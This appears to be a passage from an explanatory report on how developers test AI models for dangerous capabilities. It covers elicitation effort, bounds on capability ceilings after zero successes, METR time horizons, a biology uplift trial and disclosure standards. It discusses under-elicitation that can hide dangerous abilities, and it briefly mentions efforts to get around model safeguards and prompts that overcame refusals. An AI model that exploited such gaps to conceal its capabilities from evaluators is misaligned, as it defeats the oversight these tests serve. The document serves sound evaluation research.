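Chen and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, these bounds are the tightest possible without further information. With no information about the labels' accuracy, the range is 0 to 100%, and a valid 95% interval must be at least 95 percentage points wide on average, however many comments the models label. Assuming only that the models flag toxic comments at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help. Evaluators similarly have no upper bound on θ without a number for r_min.

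| Lowest realised share, r_min | Range for θ if p is exactly 10% | 95% upper bound on θ after 0 of 20 | After 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.7 | 10% to 14.3% | 19.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% to 20% | 27.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 10% to 50% | 69.6% | 14.8% |
| 0.1 | 10% to 100% | 100% | 29.5% |
| No floor | 10% to 100% | 100% | 100% |

A floor on r makes additional failures informative again. Even with a floor of 0.1, a hundred failures in a row bring the upper bound on the ceiling below 30%. But the floor has to hold for this model and these tasks. If the testers forgot a tool that every attack requires, r is zero and any positive floor is false.

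### Finding the tipping point

A developer that doesn't want to defend a particular floor can work backwards from its conclusion. It takes the upper bound on the tested success rate and divides by the ceiling it wants to rule out. The result is the tipping point, the realised share below which the conclusion no longer follows. For 0 of 20 and the conclusion "the ceiling is below 50%", this gives

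0.139/0.5 ≈ 0.28

The conclusion "below 50%" therefore holds only if the testers brought out at least about 28% of the ceiling, meaning that the reference effort would have raised the success rate less than 3.6-fold. The stronger conclusion "below 30%" requires at least 46%, and "below 20%" requires 70%. One success in the 20 tasks would raise the minimum for "below 50%" to 43%, while a hundred failures in a row would lower it to 6%.

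Measured gains from elicitation do not establish that 28% is a safe assumption. Splitting the token budget among several attempts raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, so the single long attempt had achieved 69% of the better score, well above the tipping point. But on a security test, the original testers of GPT-4 Turbo achieved only about 7% of the score reached with the Naptime scaffold.

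The AI Security Institute's finding that a larger token budget raised the cyber time horizon about sevenfold is more recent, but it is in hours and the tipping point is in success rates. The statistical model that METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* can convert between them. It assumes that

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Multiplying the horizon by 7 multiplies the odds by 7^β. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.6. With that slope, a model that solved half of a set of equally long tasks at the large budget would solve about 24% at the small one, for a realised share of 0.48. With a slope of 1, it would solve 12.5%, for a realised share of 0.25, which is below the tipping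 point. The slope for the Institute's cyber tasks could be either.

Several moderate shortfalls can also combine into a large one. Suppose the token cap, the single attempt and the hurried scaffold each bring out 65% of what a better choice would. If the losses compound, the realised share is 0.65³, or about 27%, which is below the 28% the conclusion needs. For network attacks, it is therefore not safe to assume that three days of scaffold work brought out at least 28%. That assumption would be much safer for a test like HealthBench, on which larger token budgets barely changed the scores.

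### Reporting a set of priors

A floor on r rules out every value below it and allows every value above it, but few people's beliefs have such a sharp cutoff. Robust Bayesian analysis instead computes the posterior for every prior a reasonable reader might hold and reports the lowest and highest results. If the whole range leads to the same decision, readers don't have to agree on a prior.

The three readers with different priors on r are a small set of this kind. After a score of 0 of 20, their probabilities that the ceiling exceeds 50% ranged from 0.12% to 31%. If a developer can accept a probability of at most 2%, the three readers would not all support the same verdict.

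Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, bring this method to language-model testing under the name HIP-LLM. They introduce it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives an average estimate of 36% for the chance of heads. If each of the prior's two numbers can be anything from 1 to 3, the average can be anywhere from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29% to 43%. (The paper prints 31% to 38%, which leaves out the most lopsided priors in the set.)

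Like HiBayES, HIP-LLM is a layered model, and tests in the same subject area share a prior. This prior combines the success rate the analyst expects in that area with how closely the analyst expects the tests to cluster around that rate. Four more numbers describe how sure the analyst is about both. HIP-LLM varies each of these four numbers over an interval, tries 160 combinations per subject area and reports the outer edges of the resulting posteriors. It also weights the tests by how often users would set each kind of task.

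To compare HIP-LLM with methods that use a single prior, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated 1,900 answers from a system whose true overall success rate was 58.6%. These are the results when every method used the correct task weights:

| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| Prior centred on the truth | 58.0% | 55.4% to 60.4% |
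| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

Allowing for many priors made HIP-LLM's interval only about a point wider than that of HiBayES. HIP-LLM's range of medians still missed the true value. That range shows how far the choice of prior can move the estimate, but it leaves out sampling error, which the 90% interval includes.

They also simulated ten times as much data and report that the choice of method then hardly mattered. But in two of the three large simulations, HIP-LLM's published median lies below its 90% interval. A median can't fall outside a 90% interval of the same posterior, so those figures need checking.

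The assumption about which tasks people give the model mattered far more than the priors did. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one real reading benchmark and 55% on another. Raising the second benchmark's weight from 10% to 90% would lower the combined score from about 87% to 59%. An analyst who varied only the priors would have reported a much narrower range.

HIP-LLM also has no term for effort. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each programming task instead of one, its success rate rose from 47.1% to 49.4%, and they treated the extra attempts as a change in the definition of success. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the set has to include priors on r.

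The developer that had records of earlier models used them to form a well-informed prior on r, but wasn't sure they applied to the new model. If p is 0.1 and readers are between 80% and 99% confident that the records apply, their probabilities that the ceiling exceeds 50% range from 8.5% down to 0.5%. The 2% limit corresponds to about 96% confidence, which the developer would need about 70 correct predictions in a row to support.

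### How far METR's time horizons moved

METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks in some 80 groups of related tasks. In March, it corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had made the fitted curves too shallow and so inflated the 50% horizons of recent AI models. The correction lowered some of these horizons by up to 20%. METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. Its horizon was about 12 hours, so few tasks were long enough to test its limits.

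| Assumption that METR varied | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Shape of the curve linking task length to success | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for errors in the human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
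| Dropping the weights for related tasks, or the very short tasks | Less than 10% either way |

The shape of the fitted curve can cause a model's estimated horizon to fall when its record improves. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real record. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few failures on trivial tasks make the standard curve slope gently, which predicts more success on very long tasks. The alteration also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Whether the model looks more or less capable after the change therefore depends on whether the reader cares about reliable performance or occasional success.

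METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally keep the estimates inside its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, and that task selection matters more than the analysis. The conclusion that time horizons are growing quickly also holds. In a January post, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate the precision of its measurements, but reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, cutting the newest model's horizon by 40% would move it back only about two and a half months on the trend.

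Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, so the claim that it could complete an eight-hour task half the time no longer holds. METR's variations show how sensitive the horizons are to the analysis. None of them changed the agent software or the token budget, so they don't show whether better elicitation would have raised the scores.

### A trial with two readings

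*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

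The trial's preregistered main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so there was no significant sign on this measure that AI helped.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

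The two results differ partly because they measure different things. The first measures whether people finished a whole sequence, which only nine did. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The second measures success on a single typical task and draws on many more successes. In cell culture alone, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 did without it.

The Bayesian model also assumes that AI has related effects across tasks, so success in cell culture raises its estimates for the other tasks. For the same three-task sequence, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, while the raw count gives 0.79. If skill at getting help with cell culture is a poor predictor of skill at getting help with DNA assembly, the pooled figure deserves less weight.

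The results don't contradict each other, because the first interval contains the second. Both intervals are compatible with AI making no difference and with it more than doubling success. The trial was too small to distinguish these possibilities. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, and they estimate that this left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reading "no significant difference" as "no difference" would be a mistake. Manski describes a similar habit in medicine, where researchers recommend keeping the existing treatment if a trial fails to show that a new one differs.

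Both intervals are evidence against a very large benefit, at least for these users and these models. But this trial relied on beginners to elicit the models' capabilities. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 accounts for chance but not for more skilled users, better tools or newer models.

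### Running every defensible analysis

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. In a multiverse analysis, analysts list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report all the results.

METR's published figures allow a small sensitivity analysis. They cover 16 combinations of assumptions: four curve shapes, with and without the public tasks, and with and without a correction for errors in the human completion times. (METR tried other curve shapes but did not report them for every combination.) Across these combinations, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 ranges from about 5 to 12 hours, with a median of about 7. METR's standard analysis gives the highest of the 16 estimates, and only four exceed 8 hours. The lowest estimates are less than half the standard one, so changes that each seem tolerable can together move the estimate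 to the edge of a typical confidence interval or beyond it.

The 16 results all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence. The analyses also aren't equally good. When METR tested how well different curves predicted held-out tasks, a version with the same slope for every model did best. On the full set of tasks, without the correction for errors in human times, that version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

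In the biology trial, a defensible choice about whom to include changes whether a result counts as statistically significant. The P-value for the advantage of AI in cell culture was 0.059 among everyone Hong and colleagues enrolled, and 0.025 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But there were four such comparisons, one for each task after the introductory one. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 among them lowers it to 0.0125, and the advantage is then not significant in either group.

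A multiverse analysis of the invented score of 0 out of 20 could combine different values of the floor on r, the confidence level, and the effective number of independent tasks. The table gives the upper bound on the ceiling for each combination.

| Lowest realised share, r_min | 20 tasks, 95% | 20 tasks, 99% | 10 tasks, 95% | 10 tasks, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 29% | 37% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 41% | 52% | 74% |
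| 0.3 | 46% | 69% | 86% | 100% |

The conclusion that the ceiling is below 50% holds in six of the 12 cases. With a floor of 0.7, it holds under either of the less favourable choices alone but not under both together. With a floor of 0.3, it fails under either one. People who trust the testers' effort therefore still have reason to debate whether the tasks were independent.

### Who chooses the range?

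The main objection to sensitivity analysis is that somebody has to choose which assumptions to vary and how far. In the last table, six of the 12 cases are favourable. Adding a row for a floor of 0.1 would make it six of 16, and removing the row for 0.3 would make it five of eight, though neither change adds any evidence. A developer that wants a reassuring result can therefore choose a range that produces one.

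Even a range chosen in good faith may leave out methods that nobody has thought of. An evaluator who had only the original GPT-4 Turbo results might well have considered a floor of 0.3 cautious, and results from the Naptime scaffold would then have shown it to be about four times too high. Likewise, if every prior in a set gives almost no weight to very low values of r, the posteriors will agree and may all be wrong.

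This objection is correct, so sensitivity analysis cannot make a verdict independent of judgment. But leaving the analysis out doesn't remove the judgment, since reading 0 of 20 as inability amounts to setting r = 1. Manski calls this kind of reporting "incredible certitude", and one type he lists is extrapolating from untenable assumptions. He notes that scientists often defend their choice of a single hypothesis as the simplest one. Setting r = 1 is simple, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

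A stated range also gives critics something to dispute. If a developer publishes a bound of 13.9% on the tested success rate and a floor of 0.5, a reader who considers 0.2 more realistic can divide by 0.2 and get 70%. A tipping point requires even less trust, because the developer doesn't have to propose a range. Readers can judge how likely it is that some method, including one not yet invented, would raise success more than 3.6-fold.

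Later work can also prove a stated floor wrong. Suppose a developer measures p as 10% and assumes a floor of 0.5, which implies a ceiling of at most 20%. If another team using no more than the reference effort then solves 35% of a large new set of similar tasks, the floor was too high. The developer could not have learned this from its original scores. If the developer had written only "the model lacks this capability", it could reply that the other team tested something different.

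Other critics complain instead that ranges are too vague to act on. Manski answers by combining them with a rule for deciding under uncertainty. One such rule, minimax regret, is to work out the most by which each option could fall short of the best choice, then pick the option with the smallest such shortfall. For the three readers' range of 0.12% to 31%, suppose needless safeguards cost 1 unit and a missed capability costs 50. If the true probability is 31%, going ahead without safeguards has an expected cost 14.8 units higher than adding them. If it is 0.12%, adding safeguards has an expected cost about 0.9 units higher than going ahead. The rule therefore favours safeguards, as it would for any cost ratio above about 5.4.

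## Measuring and reporting elicitation effort

A developer that claims its testers brought out at least half of a model's ceiling needs to report how hard they tried. According to the sceptical argument, testers often don't measure or report their effort. Outsiders will always have to guess if effort can't be measured, but if testers just haven't been recording it, they could easily start.

Most of the gap in reporting on elicitation effort is due to habit. Evaluation software can log every token and attempt, but McFadyen and colleagues found no token budget in 42 of the 61 sources they checked. The developer also knows roughly how many people worked on the scaffold and for how long. No log can record how skilled those people were or what a better team would have tried.

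### What testers can record

Suppose the developer whose model scored 0 of 20 on the network attacks had kept a log and published it with the score.

| Record | Entry in the invented log | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 20 million per attempt, and 11 of the 20 final attempts hit the cap | The cap may have caused some of the failures |
| Set-ups tried | 14, each run on all 20 tasks, all scoring zero | The zero isn't the result of one bad scaffold |
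| Staff time | Two engineers, 60 hours in total | A determined attacker could spend far more |
| Fine-tuning | None | One kind of effort is missing altogether |
| Partial progress | The average attack got to step 6 of 30 in the first week, step 9 in the second and step 13 in the third | The testers were still making the model better |
| Reason for stopping | The release date | The testers had not run out of ideas |

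The score is still 0 of 20, but few people who read this log would assume that the testers had elicited most of what the model can do. If progress had stalled at step 6 for three weeks, with most of the tokens unused, the same score would be much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

When a model fails every task, partial progress is the most useful thing to report, because scores of zero don't show whether performance is still rising. Measuring it requires tasks with intermediate steps that testers can score, such as a long network attack rather than a multiple-choice question.

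The number of set-ups supports a small calculation that needs no prior on r. Suppose the testers rank their set-ups by partial progress, with no ties, and that the order in which they tried them had nothing to do with quality. Each of the 14 set-ups and the next one is then equally likely to be the best of the 15, so the next one has a 1-in-15 chance of beating everything so far. If other people try m more after the first n, the chance that at least one of them sets a new record is

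m/(n + m)

With n = 14, another team that tries 14 more has a 50% chance of finding something better, and a thousand users who each try one together have a 98.6% chance. The formula doesn't show how much better the new record would be. It probably also understates the chance, since people who build scaffolds learn from earlier ones.

A developer also needs the log of failed set-ups to make the stronger claim that the 95% upper bound of 13.9% holds for the best of the 14 set-ups. Reporting the best of many scores usually biases a result, but this bound still holds. If the best set-up had a true success rate of 13.9%, it would have scored zero only one time in 20, whatever the other 13 did.

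Results for each task are also worth publishing. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, argues that the field needs the most detailed evaluation data possible, down to individual test items. Such data would let outsiders check whether two scaffolds fail on the same tasks, which they need to know to estimate the ceiling by the overlap method.

### Skill and methods nobody has invented

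The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft". Its protocol sets fixed practices for the scientific part, such as establishing a baseline and running a pilot study. The more intuitive and creative parts have only evolving norms, which a working group maintains.

Testers can still provide indirect evidence of their skill by saying who did the work and what those people had done before, or by showing what the same team elicited from a model with a known ability. The Institute's researchers report negative results to each other, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. An outsider could use those reports to check whether a team had missed something obvious.

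A log can't include future elicitation methods, but evaluators can make predictions about them. In 2024, METR proposed that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve a model's performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better on the test. Another team can then try to do better, and the evaluators can compare the model's later performance with what they projected.

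This replaces an unmeasurable quantity with a track record, but the record builds slowly. If later teams overturned two of an evaluator's first ten declarations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of its declarations would still be about 51%. Somebody also has to pay the second team, and a developer that has already released its model has little reason to.

### Which failures could testers have fixed?

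METR's 2024 proposal also included a way to judge elicitation effort from the model's failures. Testers first give the model decent tools and basic training in following instructions. They then review each failed run and sort the failures into three groups.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work for nearly any task, as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. "Tradeoffs" are failures with a fix that works for this task but might hurt on others. For example, a model that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens on a long task, while a hastier one would make more mistakes on other tasks.

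Testers work on all three kinds of failure using practice tasks. They can move to the final test once they have dealt with the spurious failures and every major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they can deal with the top five instead of every major one. During the final test, they still correct spurious failures but leave the real ones alone. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has an explanation and that the testers put it in the right group.

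How failures are sorted can greatly change a result. Suppose that in the 20 failed network attacks, the scaffold cut off the model's output nine times, the model ran out of tokens through excessive checking four times, and it chose a hopeless attack seven times. METR's method lets testers either fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Counting the nine spurious failures as successes gives a score of 45%, and also counting the four token-limit tradeoffs raises it to 65%. Rerunning is better, because a model whose output is no longer cut off may fail for some other reason. If it solved three of the nine on the second try, the score would be 15%.

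The "real" group is the weak point, because whether a failure has an obvious fix depends on what the testers know how to fix. Before the Naptime scaffold appeared, the testers who got 5% from GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows could reasonably have called most of its failures real. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not tested whether the groups behave as it expected. Even so, if a developer published how it sorted the failures, critics could pick a specific "real" failure and show how to fix it.

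### What official guidance asks evaluators to write down

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, covers much of what is in the invented log. The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, tells independent evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. For each change, they should note the reason and the effect on the results. They should also document how much reasoning the model could do, how many attempts it had, whether its safeguards were on, and any efforts to get around them.

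Companies that host the same model may run it with different limits on how much text it can handle, or in a compressed form that makes it less capable, so even a careful evaluator could test a degraded copy. The network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

It also recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of them, and keep 20–30% for the final score. This prevents them from overstating a model's ability by fitting the set-up to the test, but it leaves few tasks for the final score when tasks are scarce. With 20 network attacks, only four to six would remain. If the model failed all of those, the 95% upper bound on its success rate under the tested set-up would be between 39% and 53%, compared with 13.9% if it failed all 20.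 Evaluators who hold back a quarter of their tasks would need 80 in total to have 20 for the final score.

Holding back some tasks from tuning matters much less for a claim of inability. Tuning on the test tasks raises the score, so a model that still fails all 20 has failed under favourable conditions, and the developer can count all 20 failures as evidence. The developer would need the held-back tasks only if the model started to succeed and they wanted to know how often it would succeed on new tasks.

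The international network limits its guidance to automated tests of models, though it thinks many of the practices carry over to agent tests, such as a network attack with tools and a scaffold. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still leave readers to decide what 60 hours of work implies about r.

Much of the document builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST was seeking public comment on a draft in February 2026, and the network still cited the initial public draft in July. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), has the more general aim of giving people enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

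European rules have more force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The network notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The script that gave ten laboratories the same misleading zero would meet the reproducibility requirement. External validity is more demanding because results must hold up under real-world conditions. A developer can't demonstrate it when claiming that a model lacks a capability if real attackers would use better tools than its testers did.

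Researchers have also tried to establish good practice by asking experts. The Evals-Consensus initiative used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the initiative as, in effect, a protocol registered in advance with participants from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. In June, the initiative published its first guidance, which asks evaluators to adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and reporting evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that also informed a Delphi exercise. Two reviewers took part in each step because much of the process depended on subjective judgment.

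Agreement among experts is a sensible basis for a reporting form, since a form is only useful if everyone fills in the same one. It is much weaker evidence that a given amount of elicitation effort is enough. That has to be tested by checking whether the conclusions of evaluations that met the agreed standard stayed the same when another team tried harder.

Registering a test in advance would also make it easier to see when a developer stops early. The network considers it best practice for evaluators to plan their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model. If the hypothetical developer had committed beforehand to 300 hours of scaffold work, or to continuing until partial progress had been flat for two weeks, it couldn't have cut the test short for the release date without visibly breaking that commitment.

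### The same conditions or the best conditions?

Guidance on effort has to deal with a conflict between two reasonable aims. People who compare models want to test them all in the same way, while people who want to know what a model can do need to find the conditions that suit it. A made-up example with two models and two set-ups shows how much this can matter:

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
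| Model X | 10% | 40% |
| Model Y | 30% | 20% |

Model Y scores three times as high as Model X when testers use set-up A for both, but X scores 40% and Y scores 30% when testers use the best set-up for each. A developer whose rule required safeguards at 35% would clear Model X if it tested the model only with A.

The network handles this by separating how a model produces its answers from how testers grade them. Testers should always grade every model the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the question, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers should use a model's results under the best conditions to decide whether it has reached a threshold. Scores under identical conditions are still worth publishing, because they show how models change from one generation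 to the next.

Comparing models under their best conditions can also be unfair. If testers tried 14 set-ups on Model X and two on Model Y, they had more chances to find a good one for X, and some of X's lead may come from those extra attempts. Testers can reduce this problem by working the same number of hours on each model while letting the prompts differ. Readers can check whether they did so only if the log covers both models.

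"The best conditions" still needs a limit, such as the resources of a particular attacker. A criminal group might have two competent programmers, three months and $50,000 for computing. Its programmers could put in about 1,000 hours, while the invented developer's engineers put in 60, or 6% as many. The realised share isn't necessarily 6%, because scores don't rise in proportion to hours, and the developer may have advantages that the group lacks, such as a version of the model that never refuses. But the comparison shows a gap of 940 hours, and the developer can either close it or explain why the extra hours wouldn't have helped.

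Naming an attacker is much harder for models with openly released weights. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* summarises a RAND paper that recommends testing such models without safeguards, fine-tuning them for the dangerous task and approximating the worst feasible misuse. The newsletter's contributors liked the approach but thought RAND had not fully worked out how to keep the tests proportionate to the risk.

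Testers also have to decide whether to test a model or a product. AISI reported after a network meeting in late 2025 that members agreed whole AI systems need to be evaluated, but had not settled how. A product may come with search, memory and a professionally built scaffold, so an evaluator who tests the bare model with a homemade scaffold could get less out of it than an ordinary customer would.

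### What gets disclosed

The largest audit of disclosure, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found 18,574 academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of those available in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%.

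More than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis might never learn that the researchers used a small, cheap model with its reasoning switched off.

The audit's headline figure is less certain. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. But most papers gave no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who document their tests carefully also use better models.

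Gringras and Salahshoor also show how small shortfalls compound. If nine choices in a test each bring out 95% of what they could, the test brings out 63% of the ceiling. At 90% each, it brings out 39%. By the same arithmetic, nine choices at 87% would bring out about 29%, barely above the 28% minimum a developer needs to conclude from 0 successes in 20 that the ceiling is below 50%. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real shortfalls interact and can partly offset each other.

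Their attempt to put realistic numbers on the shortfalls gives a total of about 12%, but several of the comparisons behind it change the model as well as the effort. For example, the scaffold figure comes partly from switching between two versions of Claude. The 12% is therefore an illustration and shouldn't be used as an estimate of r.

These rates come from academics testing chatbots for medical journals, so they don't carry over to developers with safety teams. Information about developers comes mostly from their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' published safety policies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17%, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would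 have reached only 39%.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company could test thoroughly and write a vague policy, or do the reverse. The assessors found that companies often reserve the right to act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell later whether they kept their promises.

The law may also give developers a reason to be vague. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. A promise of "appropriate" elicitation is much harder to break than a promise of 300 hours. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report the hours they spent, whatever they had promised.

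*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of how developers of safety benchmarks understand the benchmarks' use, found that companies often update their internal evaluations using customer logs and the results of simulated attacks, but rarely document these updates for outsiders. It calls for at least a high-level description of the methods. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its two most recent releases, according to the 2026 AI Index.

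Checking company reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests, is slow. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts usually worked independently on each evaluation, marking every STREAM criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The whole group then reviewed the judgments, and each company's safety team had a chance to object. The analysts found that some subjective judgment was unavoidable even with a detailed rubric. A checklist can establish that a report mentions a token budget, but not that the budget was big enough.

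### Reading a finding of "not reached"

Reporting hours and tokens may not be enough. For example, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, it relied on the model's similarity to Claude Mythos 5.1, including several shared weaknesses.

This argument compares two models, so it depends on the elicitation effort behind both sets of tests. If testers under-elicited Mythos 5.1, the mistake carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.5, however carefully they tested the newer model. Readers therefore have to trust the elicitation of Mythos 5.1, even though the card is not about that model.

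The reader also has to assume that the two models would still be close under greater elicitation effort. On cyber tasks, newer models have tended to gain more from larger token budgets. Nobody has shown or ruled out the same pattern on biology tests. Running both models at several token budgets would test the assumption directly.

The weaknesses are decent evidence that the model lacks the ability if they are "real" failures in METR's sense. If a biologist could work around them with better instructions or by checking the model's answers, they reflect the testers' set-up more than the model's ability. It would help to know what the testers did to overcome each weakness and how far they got.

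Comparing each new model with the previous one also becomes riskier as the series gets longer. If a developer clears four models in a row because each is only 1.3 times as capable as the last on some measure, the fourth is almost three times as capable as the model the developer tested in depth. A developer can avoid this by naming the last model that went through full elicitation and comparing every new one with it. It could also state in advance how large a difference would require new tests, which would answer thezvi's complaint that outsiders can't tell what result would have changed Anthropic's decision.

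### What developers can keep private

There are good reasons not to publish everything. A scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into networks can also help attackers, as can a list of prompts that overcame the model's refusals. Publishing test tasks can put the answers into later models' training data. A developer may also have spent a lot of money on elicitation methods that would improve its competitors' products.

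These reasons apply much less to the quantity of the work than to its contents. An attacker learns almost nothing from the fact that two engineers tried 14 set-ups in 60 hours and stopped because of the release date. A developer could publish every entry in the invented log without revealing a single prompt. One entry, that scores were still rising, carries some risk because attackers could infer that more effort would probably get more out of the model. It is also the entry that matters most to everyone who relies on the verdict.

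Third-party evaluators working inside AI companies could see the details that developers keep private. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator inside the company could read the transcripts and ask the engineers why they stopped. She could judge their skill better than someone who only read the report, and might spot a missing tool that made every attack fail. Best of all, she could spend a few weeks on elicitation herself and see whether the score changed. If it didn't, that would be stronger evidence about r than anything the developer could write about its own effort.

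An outside reviewer's value depends on her access, her freedom to publish and her methods. If she can see the log but not run the model, she can catch careless testing but can't try methods the testers didn't think of. If she needs the company's permission to publish, it may let her do so only when she agrees with its conclusion. And if she works in the same way as the company's own engineers, she is likely to miss what they missed.
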